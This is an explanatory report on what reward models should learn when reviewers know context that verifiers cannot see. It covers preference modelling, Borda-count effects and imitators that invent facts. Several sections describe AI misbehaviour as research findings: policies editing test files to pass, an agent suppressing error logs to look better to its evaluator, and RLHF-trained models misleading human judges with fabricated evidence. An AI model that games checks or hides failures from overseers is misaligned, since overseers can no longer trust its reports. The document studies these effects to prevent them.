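# What reward models should be trained to judge when only some claims can be checked

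## Reward models, verifiers and the choice of a training target

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system, called the policy, while the policy is being trained. The policy is usually a large language model, and training pushes it towards outputs that score well. Developers use reward models because there is no formula for many of the things they want from a language model, such as a helpful answer or a code change that a colleague would accept. People can judge such outputs but cannot read millions of them, so the reward model learns to predict their judgements.

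How well this works depends on the training target, which is the output developers reward the reward model itself for producing. The usual target is the reviewer's verdict that one output is better than another, or that an output passes. But reviewers often know things that never reach the reward model, such as what a colleague said last week. Developers can instead target the reviewer's full reasoning, or answers to narrow questions that the available evidence can settle. The choice matters because the policy will learn whatever habits the reward model rewards.

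### From judgements to a reward

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that most later work builds on. They hired about 40 contractors and had them rank sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, each showing which of two responses the contractor preferred. They then took a language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number.

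The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. Comparisons alone therefore cannot establish what score is good enough.

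Judgements of single responses can supply that threshold. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes both kinds of data, with 66,000 pairs compared for helpfulness and 106,000 prompts whose responses were labelled safe or unsafe. A language model judged each helpfulness pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled. Human labels are noisier than the formula might suggest. The contractors in the 2022 study agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of one person's choices would often be wrong about another's.

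In the last step, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In DeepSeek-AI's version, the policy writes a group of 16 answers to a question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a result above zero become more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference version of itself. The algorithm doesn't check whether a reward was deserved. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that it amplifies whatever earns reward, including mistakes.

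### Scalar models, generative models and programs

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes in text and outputs one number. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, object that the number is opaque. A developer cannot tell from a low score whether an error, the tone or the length lowered it.

A generative reward model writes out its reasons before it gives a verdict. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) treats these explicit reasons as the fundamental difference between generative and scalar reward models. Developers can inspect the written rationale and also train on it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-AI included the chain of reasoning that led to each reward in its reward model's preference data, to guard against exploitation. Pan and colleagues add that generative models perform better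 on unfamiliar data and that developers can sample several judgements and take a majority vote.

A program with no learned parts can also do the scoring, by comparing a final answer with an answer key or running code against a set of tests. "Verifier" is a broader term for anything that decides whether an output meets a stated requirement, including both programs and models that receive a question and some evidence. Large training runs combine these methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one that used rule-based checkers for logic and code, model-based verifiers for science and engineering questions, a generative reward model for open-ended answers, and a language-model judge with a rubric (a list of criteria) for research reports.

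Programs are less erratic than models, but they also make errors, and whether they wrongly accept or wrongly reject depends on what they check. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a language-model verifier produced 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances. Software tests tend to accept too much. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed. These errors do not average out because, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses, weak tests that accept a wrong program once will accept it every time.

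### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Practitioners had often seen it before *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first systematic measurement. To avoid the cost of human labels, the study used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

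The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with one formula for each optimisation method, where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. The gold score follows d(α − βd) when the developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the best proxy score, and d(α − β log d) when the developer trains the policy by reinforcement learning. In both, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation lowers the gold score. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

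Larger proxies and more data raised the peak. The standard precaution, a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, did not measurably improve the trade-off and acted much like stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and worked out that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. If data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the achievable gain by only about 40%.

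In these experiments, the gold model and its proxies received the same text, and the gold model labelled it without noise. Hacking still appeared, and the only cause was that the proxies were imperfect copies of the gold model. The experiments leave out a further source of error, which arises when a human reviewer knows things that the reward model is not given.

Reward hacking can occur without a learned reward model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a very simple example. The policy must produce twelve digits, but the verifier checks only the last two, so a hack that gets those two right earns the same reward as a correct answer. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that in real coding tasks, before its developers added defences, agents read the project's version history in 4.6 to 20.5% of cases and edited the test files in 2.4 to 19.4%.

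Some flaws in a verifier harm training far more than others, and the error rate is a poor guide to which ones do. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The policy still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on a maths benchmark, against 75.85% with clean rewards. In another experiment, the verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The policy could learn to write "python", whereas the random reversals gave it no pattern to exploit. Policies also leave some loopholes unused. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training on a benchmark's original tests, about three per task, with training on roughly a hundred generated tests per task. The amount of wrong code that the weak tests rewarded stayed flat throughout training.

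### Why checkable tasks train well

Despite these faults, programs that check answers have produced some of the clearest gains in the field. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, a version of its model, using only rewards for correct final answers and proper formatting. Its average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large training runs. It did use them for general helpfulness and safety, but added the preference-based reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

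The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, generalises from results of this kind. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do: a sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to verify. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
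- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, and does not merely pass or fail them.

Wei's claim is more a rule of thumb than a law. His main evidence is that AI has so far solved most popular benchmarks, and most of them are easy to verify. But he also notes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks that could have counted against his claim. The essay may be more useful for its observation that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance. An answer key lets anybody mark a hard maths problem, and a thorough set of tests does the same for some programming problems.

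Code review shows how a task can meet several of the conditions but not the one about quality. Tests run fast and in parallel, but they only partly track what a reviewer wants. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents. Roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and METR corrected for this inconsistency in its estimate of one half.

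### A code change with four objections

In a discussion of flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI attributes part of the mismatch to how software teams work. Issues and code changes come out of long exchanges between people, so the description, the merged code and the tests do not always match. The rest of this report uses a small invented example to illustrate the problem.

A reviewer rejects a code change for four reasons: the change removes a null check (a guard against missing data), no test covers empty input, the change will break a billing job, and the team agreed last week to freeze the module. The verifier receives only the change and the tests.

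| The reviewer's reason | What would settle it | Do the change and the tests settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The change removes a null check | The deleted lines | Yes |
| No test covers empty input | The test files | Yes |
| The change will break a billing job | The billing job's code, or a trial run | No, unless one of the tests happens to run that job |
| The team agreed to freeze the module | A record of the agreement | No |

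The missing null check and the missing test are observable claims, because the verifier can settle them from the material it has. The freeze is hidden context, a fact that shaped the judgement but left no trace in that material. The billing job falls between the two. A careful reader of the change might suspect a problem, for instance if it renames a function that other programs are likely to call, but couldn't confirm it from the material alone.

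Even the observable claims settle only part of the question. The deleted lines prove that the null check is gone, but whether that matters depends on whether missing data can ever reach this function, and the answer may lie in files that the verifier does not have. The word "reject" also doesn't show which reason was decisive. Perhaps the reviewer would have approved the change with two comments if the module had not been frozen. In that case, the same change with the same tests would have been approved two weeks earlier, which limits how well any model can predict the verdict from this material.

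### The candidate targets

A developer with thousands of such reviews has to decide what the reward model should learn to produce.

The simplest training target is the reviewer's verdict, accept or reject. Every review already contains one, and it reflects everything the reviewer considered, including things nobody would have thought to write down.

If the target is the full reasoning, the reward model learns to produce all four objections along with the rejection. The best argument for this target is that a reward model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (2026) found that policies learn to exploit such models, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that training on verdicts alone moved a model's reasons further from human ones.

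A review can be split into checkable questions, such as "does the change remove a null check?", and the verifier answers only those it can settle from the material it has. This makes each judgement simpler, and *AutoRule* (2025) argues that a verifier that checks only yes-or-no rules makes fewer errors and leaves the policy less room for reward hacking.

A mixture adds several of these signals. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, combines a language-model judge's rubric scores with program checks at a ratio of nine to one. The judge scores qualities that no program can test, and the program checks keep the total reward tied to an objective measure when the policy starts tailoring its outputs to please the judge.

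## What the verifier can see, and the best it can predict

All of these targets have the same limit when a verdict depends on context the verifier can't see. The frozen module makes this limit easy to calculate.

Suppose a developer collects thousands of reviews of code changes that look identical to the verifier. In 30% of the cases the team had frozen the module, and the reviewer rejected 90% of those changes. In the other 70% there was no freeze, and the reviewer rejected 20%. The overall rejection rate is

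0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The verifier cannot tell the cases apart, so it has to make the same prediction for all of them, and the best prediction is 41%. To see why, count a rejection as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and suppose that training penalises the squared gap between the prediction q and the verdict. The average penalty is

0.41(1 − q)² + 0.59q² = (q − 0.41)² + 0.2419

The first term is zero when q is 0.41. The second does not depend on q, so training cannot reduce it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that a model minimising squared error converges on the average over whatever it cannot see.

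More reviews would make the 41% estimate more precise but would not change the underlying rate. A larger model might memorise the verdicts in its training set, but it would do no better on new changes. Asking the model to reproduce the reviewer's reasons does not help either, because it would have to invent the freeze. Only extra material, such as a record of the freeze, can improve the best possible prediction. If the verifier could see the freeze, it would predict 90% or 20%, and the average penalty would fall from 0.242 to 0.139. Its best guess at the verdict would be right 83% of the time instead of 59%.

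The 41% is right on average but wrong in each case, which matters once the policy has a choice. Suppose the policy could also fix the problem outside the module, with a clumsier patch that the reviewer accepts 65% of the time whether or not there is a freeze. The reward model gives changes to the module a 59% chance of acceptance, so it always scores the clumsier patch higher. But when there is no freeze, the reviewer accepts 80% of changes to the module. A policy that changed the module only when there was no freeze, and used the clumsier patch otherwise, would get 75.5% of its changes accepted rather than 65%. Training against this reward model would discourage that behaviour, even if the policy itself could read the team's messages.

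Real code changes are rarely identical, and a reward model will use any visible detail that tends to accompany the hidden fact. Suppose a quarter of the changes have one-line descriptions because people were in a hurry, and a freeze was in force for 60% of those but only 20% of the rest. The best prediction is then a 62% chance of rejection for changes with short descriptions and 34% for the others. These predictions are more accurate than a flat 41%, so training will favour them. But the reviewer never cared about the descriptions. A policy can lower its predicted chance of rejection from 62% to 34% by writing a longer description, which has no effect on the freeze. Hidden context can therefore make reward hacking possible even when the reward model fits its data perfectly.

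### What comparisons do to hidden context

When a reward model learns from separate verdicts, its best prediction is a simple average. Many reward models learn from comparisons instead, and the effects of hidden context then combine in a less simple way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for facts like the freeze, and also for the identity of the person giving the feedback, the date, the instructions they were following, and random lapses in their judgement. They prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to feedback with hidden context ranks the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count, a quantity from voting theory, is the average probability that people prefer it to another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

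A small example shows how this can go wrong. Five reviewers compare three fixes for a bug, and the reward model has no information about which reviewer made which comparison. The first two rows give the value of each fix to a reviewer, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Fix A | Fix B | Fix C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of three reviewers | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Value to each of the other two | 4 | 6 | 5 |
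| Average value | 7.6 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Share of reviewers who prefer it to each rival | 60% (to B), 60% (to C) | 40% (to A), 100% (to C) | 40% (to A), 0% (to B) |
| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Fix A has the highest average value, and a majority of reviewers prefers it to each of the others. Fix B has the highest Borda count, so the reward model ranks it first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these percentages gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, although 60% of the reviewers prefer A.

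Fix C causes the reversal. B wins all five of its comparisons with C, while A wins only three of its five. If the developer removed C from the data, A would come first. The ranking of two good outputs can therefore depend on which bad outputs are in the comparisons.

Fix A is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, lists failure to choose such an option as one of the known defects that reward models inherit from Borda count. The survey also repeats Dai and Fleisig's caution about the comparison with voting, which is that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of outputs, and the ones people compare change as the model does.

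Comparisons also lose information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the minority, this information could determine whether they can afford college. Mentioning the grant does more good on average, but leaving it out has the higher Borda count. The researchers prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that this ranking matches the Borda ranking when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. They consider average value an imperfect standard because it can give too much weight to the people with the most extreme preferences.

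### Predicting a spread of scores

The remedy proposed in the same study, distributional preference learning, is to have the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that people prefer response A to response B is

Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Large values of σ pull the probability towards 50%, so the model can represent disagreement about a response separately from its average quality. A second, categorical version divides the probability among a fixed set of possible scores.

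The researchers first tried this on artificial data. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number. An option at 0.8 or above was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a coin flip the model could not see, so its average value was still its number. The scores from an ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option at 0.9 equal to one at 0.4. The distributional model gave a wide spread of scores to the options affected by the coin flip, as intended.

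They then used a public dataset in which people had judged some pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When the two halves are mixed, the criterion becomes hidden context because the model can't see which one people used. The r² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from things the model can see, was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. In the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the data lowered r² in both versions, but its absolute value depends heavily on the version, so a single r² is a poor measure of how much context is missing.

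The mixture also had a practical drawback. The team gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
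| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, both, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, scored by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring, because the distributional models were slightly worse than the ordinary one when judged by their means. Scoring by the first percentile penalises responses that might be very bad under one of the criteria, such as a helpful answer to a harmful request. The mean-and-variance version improved less, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and lost two points of helpfulness accuracy.

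In the code-review problem, such a model might learn that verdicts on this module vary widely, but it still could not tell which of today's changes fall under a freeze. Scoring by a low percentile would penalise every change to the module, including the 70% that the freeze does not affect. That may be a sensible way to handle risk if breaking a freeze is disastrous, but it adds no information about any particular change.

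### When the reviewer sees only part of the work

So far the reviewer has known more than the reward model. But the reviewer can also be the one missing information, because an AI agent working on a computer does many things that the person evaluating it never sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers train a policy on such a person's comparisons.

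In this model, the evaluator makes some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and compares pieces of work by their expected value under that belief. Because standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it learns how good the work looks and trains the policy to maximise that apparent value.

The evaluator can make two kinds of error. The overestimation error is the amount by which a piece of work looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

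- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better to the evaluator.
- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error but is worth less in truth. The evaluator has a more accurate picture, and the policy has paid too much to provide it.

Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

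In their main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log file. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which always works, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, installing both is worth 11, and a failed attempt at CUDA brings the total to −4. The agent can also add a short command that discards error messages. A failure hidden this way is worth −5 because the evaluator would object to the concealment.

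Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the log shows that the drivers installed but contains nothing about CUDA. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or it may have hidden a failure, which is worth −5. An evaluator who considers these equally likely will value this log at −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure that appears in the log.

| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
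|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks best to the evaluator, so RLHF selects the policy that hides them. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5 points. If r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, RLHF favors hiding whenever the evaluator, on seeing a log with no errors, thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r). Here r is 1, so RLHF would favor logging only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that such a log hid a failure.

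More suspicion does not always help. Suppose instead that CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure. Stopping after the drivers is the best policy, with a true value of 1, but it looks like a cover-up, so its apparent value is −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the probable failure has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so RLHF selects it. This is overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail just to show that it has nothing to hide. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is best, but RLHF will not select it at any level of suspicion.

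Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy shows at least one of the two failures when compared with any truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher apparent value than the optimal one but a lower true value, so it must have a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification.

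The result depends on the assumptions that each state of the computer always produces the same observation and that comparisons are unlimited. The evaluator must also choose between options with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the values they expect the options to have. Their belief may depend only on what they observe and must not change as the policy changes. An evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it would remove the gap between apparent and true value, even without observing anything, but the researchers consider that unrealistic. People may become more suspicious as they catch agents hiding errors, but a reward model trained once on old comparisons will not, so it fits the assumption of a fixed belief quite well.

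If developers knew the evaluator's beliefs, they could try to correct for them. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations based on the installation example and a similar one. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took the beliefs into account found it in three of the four, failing only in the case in the table. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the comparisons determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A learner could give success with suppression an enormous value and success without it a correspondingly low one, and still match all of the evaluator's choices. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons did not determine the values in that case either.

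### A disputed experiment with human evaluators

These results concern idealised evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for similar effects in real people. They trained one language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. For the story task, they tried two learned reward models, a general one based on chatbot users' preferences and a task-specific one based on people's evaluations of arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how their evaluators checked programs.

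They then hired 35 people to judge the story answers within three minutes each and 10 students to judge the programs within ten minutes. The first group could consult the story, and the second could write tests and run the program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more outputs, but the share of correct outputs hardly increased.

| | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before RLHF | Wrong outputs judged correct, after RLHF |
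|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. On the stories, the trained model was better at inventing or selecting evidence for a wrong answer. On programming, its code was more tangled and often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard training.

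A later review of their code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, disputes that the training was standard. In the story task, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so they could not check an answer and could only learn which arguments tend to sound right. The review criticizes the paper for not mentioning this. An appendix to the paper lists the reward models' inputs, which do not include the story, but the paper does not discuss the omission.

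The policy also lacked most of the story, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens (word fragments) and the stories average about 5,000. The replication team used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86 to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. In the team's reruns of the original setup, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

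The team then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The reward rose too, and the reward hacking disappeared.

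In a further run, the team kept the new model and the other changes but took the story away from the reward model and again shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, as the information ceiling would suggest, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing story accounts for most of the lost accuracy, but this run does not support the team's claim that it fully explains the reward hacking. The change of model or of prompting may have prevented the pattern from returning, and the team did not test them separately.

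Wen and colleagues told the team that the limited information was deliberate, because people supervising an AI system often cannot read everything either. They pointed out that the human judges in the earlier study that supplied the task-specific data had not seen the whole story. According to ICLR Blogposts, however, those judges had other sources of information. The original design also has an awkward mismatch, since the people who judged the final answers could consult the story and the reward model could not.

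The rerun undermines the claim that ordinary training with adequate information produced the misleading answers about stories. It did not repeat the human study, the runs with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. The task-specific reward model was also missing the story, so the same objection applies to its result. The programming result is stronger, though it has flaws. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the policy's input, and a cap of 384 tokens on its programs may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But the evaluators had the complete programs and could run them, and they still accepted many more of the wrong ones after training.

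Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a reward based on whether the answer was correct or the program passed every test. Correctness improved, and people's rate of accepting wrong outputs rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. The replication team accepts that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and says this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

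## Training on the reviewer's written reasoning

A verdict records very little of what a reviewer noticed. The written review of the code change lists all four objections, so a reward model that learns to write such reviews should learn more from each review than it would from the verdict alone.

Written critiques can be inspected, and they can also suggest improvements, as *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, points out. Asking for reasons may also improve the verdicts, because annotators who must justify a choice tend to make it more carefully, according to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that training on verdicts alone lets a reward model be right for the wrong reasons, because when there are only two responses to choose between, a worthless critique can easily end in the right choice, and training then reinforces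 that critique.

### Critic-RM and the first generative verifiers

Two projects from 2024 showed that training on written reasons could improve a reward model's verdicts, though neither used reviewers' own words. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a language model write critiques and kept the good ones. They trained a reward model to both write critiques and predict scores. They report that this method, Critic-RM, was 3.7 to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and language-model judges.

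In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to check solutions to maths problems. The verifier writes out a step-by-step check and then answers the question "Is the answer correct?" The score is the probability it gives to "Yes", averaged over 32 written checks to reduce the effect of a single bad one. In one example, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for buying both, but the solution overlooked the word "each" and gave the price of the pair as 8 dollars. A conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier wrote that the pair should cost 16 dollars and scored the solution 0.0015.

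On a set of grade-school problems, choosing the solution that the generative verifier scored highest raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4%. The gain over a conventional verifier was smaller. On college mathematics, which neither verifier had trained on, the generative one reached 56.1% and the conventional one 53%. A version that answered only "Yes" or "No" did about as well as a conventional verifier or slightly better, so most of the advantage came from the written reasons.

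Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training rationales for the maths problems with a correct reference solution in its prompt. The verifier never received that solution, but learning to imitate the rationales still worked. The reviewer has a similar advantage in knowing about the freeze. However, a verifier can calculate the 16 dollars from the problem itself, while reasoning about a code change cannot reveal what a team agreed last week.

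Later projects mostly used reinforcement learning. They rewarded correct verdicts and sometimes also rewarded reasons that matched a human reference. As a baseline, Li and colleagues included a model trained only to imitate human critiques. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Preference pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
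| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Rewarding correct verdicts | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rewarding correct verdicts and matching reasons | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |

Imitation made the smaller model worse than no training. Verdict training had five times as much data, so comparing it with imitation is unfair, but the method in the last row used the same 12,000 pairs as imitation and also beat it. Li and colleagues' own method kept improving as they increased the number of human critiques available to it from none to 12,000, so the critiques do contain useful information. Copying the text seems to be a poor way to extract that information, even when the model can read the responses the annotators are judging.

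### How a perfect imitator invents facts

Hidden context creates another problem that better imitation cannot solve. In the running example, 30% of the look-alike changes concern a frozen module, and the reviewer rejects 90% of those. Suppose the reviewer cites the freeze in each of these rejections and in no other review. Then 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of the reviews of look-alike changes mention the freeze.

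A language model learns to imitate text by predicting each next word, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the reviewer actually wrote. If p is the model's probability of citing the freeze, the average penalty for that part of the review is

−0.27 log p − 0.73 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 0.27. A perfect imitator therefore cites the freeze in 27% of its reviews. Since it cannot tell the cases apart, it does so equally often whether or not there is a freeze.

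| In 1,000 reviews | Module frozen | Module not frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer cites the freeze | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| Imitator cites the freeze | 81 | 189 | 270 |

The imitator cites a freeze in 27% of reviews and is wrong in 70% of those, so it makes a false claim in 0.27 × 0.7 = 18.9% of all reviews. It rejects the change each time it makes a false claim. The reviewer would have accepted 80% of those changes, so the imitator wrongly rejects about 15% of all changes because of an agreement that does not exist.

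These figures assume that the cases look exactly alike, that the reviewer always cites the freeze when it is the reason for a rejection, and that the model writes each kind of review as often as the reviewer does. If the reviewer cited the freeze in only half of those rejections, the false statements would fall to 9% of reviews. If hurried one-line descriptions were some evidence of a freeze, as in the earlier example, the false statements would fall only to 16%. If a developer had the model always give its most probable claim and verdict, it would never falsely cite a freeze, but it would accept every change.

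More generally, if a hidden fact holds in a share f of look-alike cases, and the reviewer cites it in a share c of those, the imitator states it falsely in f × c × (1 − f) of all reviews. Rare facts lead to fewer false statements, but a larger share of the imitator's statements about them are false. If a freeze occurred in 5% of cases, 95% of the imitator's references to a freeze would be wrong.

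Dropping the human text does not reliably prevent such claims. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a reward model without human feedback by favouring critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same material. This would probably discourage a claim that appears in 27% of the critiques, but it could reinforce a false claim that appears in most of them.

### When a model treats its own words as evidence

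An invented freeze also affects what the model writes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this kind of error with a game in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the game that omit the prize's location learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 50%.

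The expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is, but the model's own choice is not. Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion when a model treats its own past output as if the expert had produced it. They express the difference with the do-operator from causal inference. P(prize | box 1) is 100%, the chance of a prize given that the expert opened box 1. P(prize | do(box 1)) is 50%, the chance when somebody opens box 1 without knowing where the prize is. The deluded model uses the first probability where it needs the second.

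The same thing happens in code review if the reasons come before the verdict. In the training data, every review that cites a freeze ends in a rejection. Once the imitator has written that the module is frozen, it always rejects the change, even though its own sentence is no evidence of a freeze and the correct probability of rejection is still 41%. If it doesn't cite a freeze, it rejects with a probability of 0.14/0.73, or 19%.

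Averaging over many sampled reviews, as Zhang and colleagues did with their rationales, gives 0.27 × 100% + 0.73 × 19% = 41%. This is the ceiling from the previous section, which a model trained only on verdicts could also reach. The averaged score is sound, but the rationales don't improve it. Readers, and any policy that uses the rationales to revise its work, will still encounter a false freeze in almost one in five of them.

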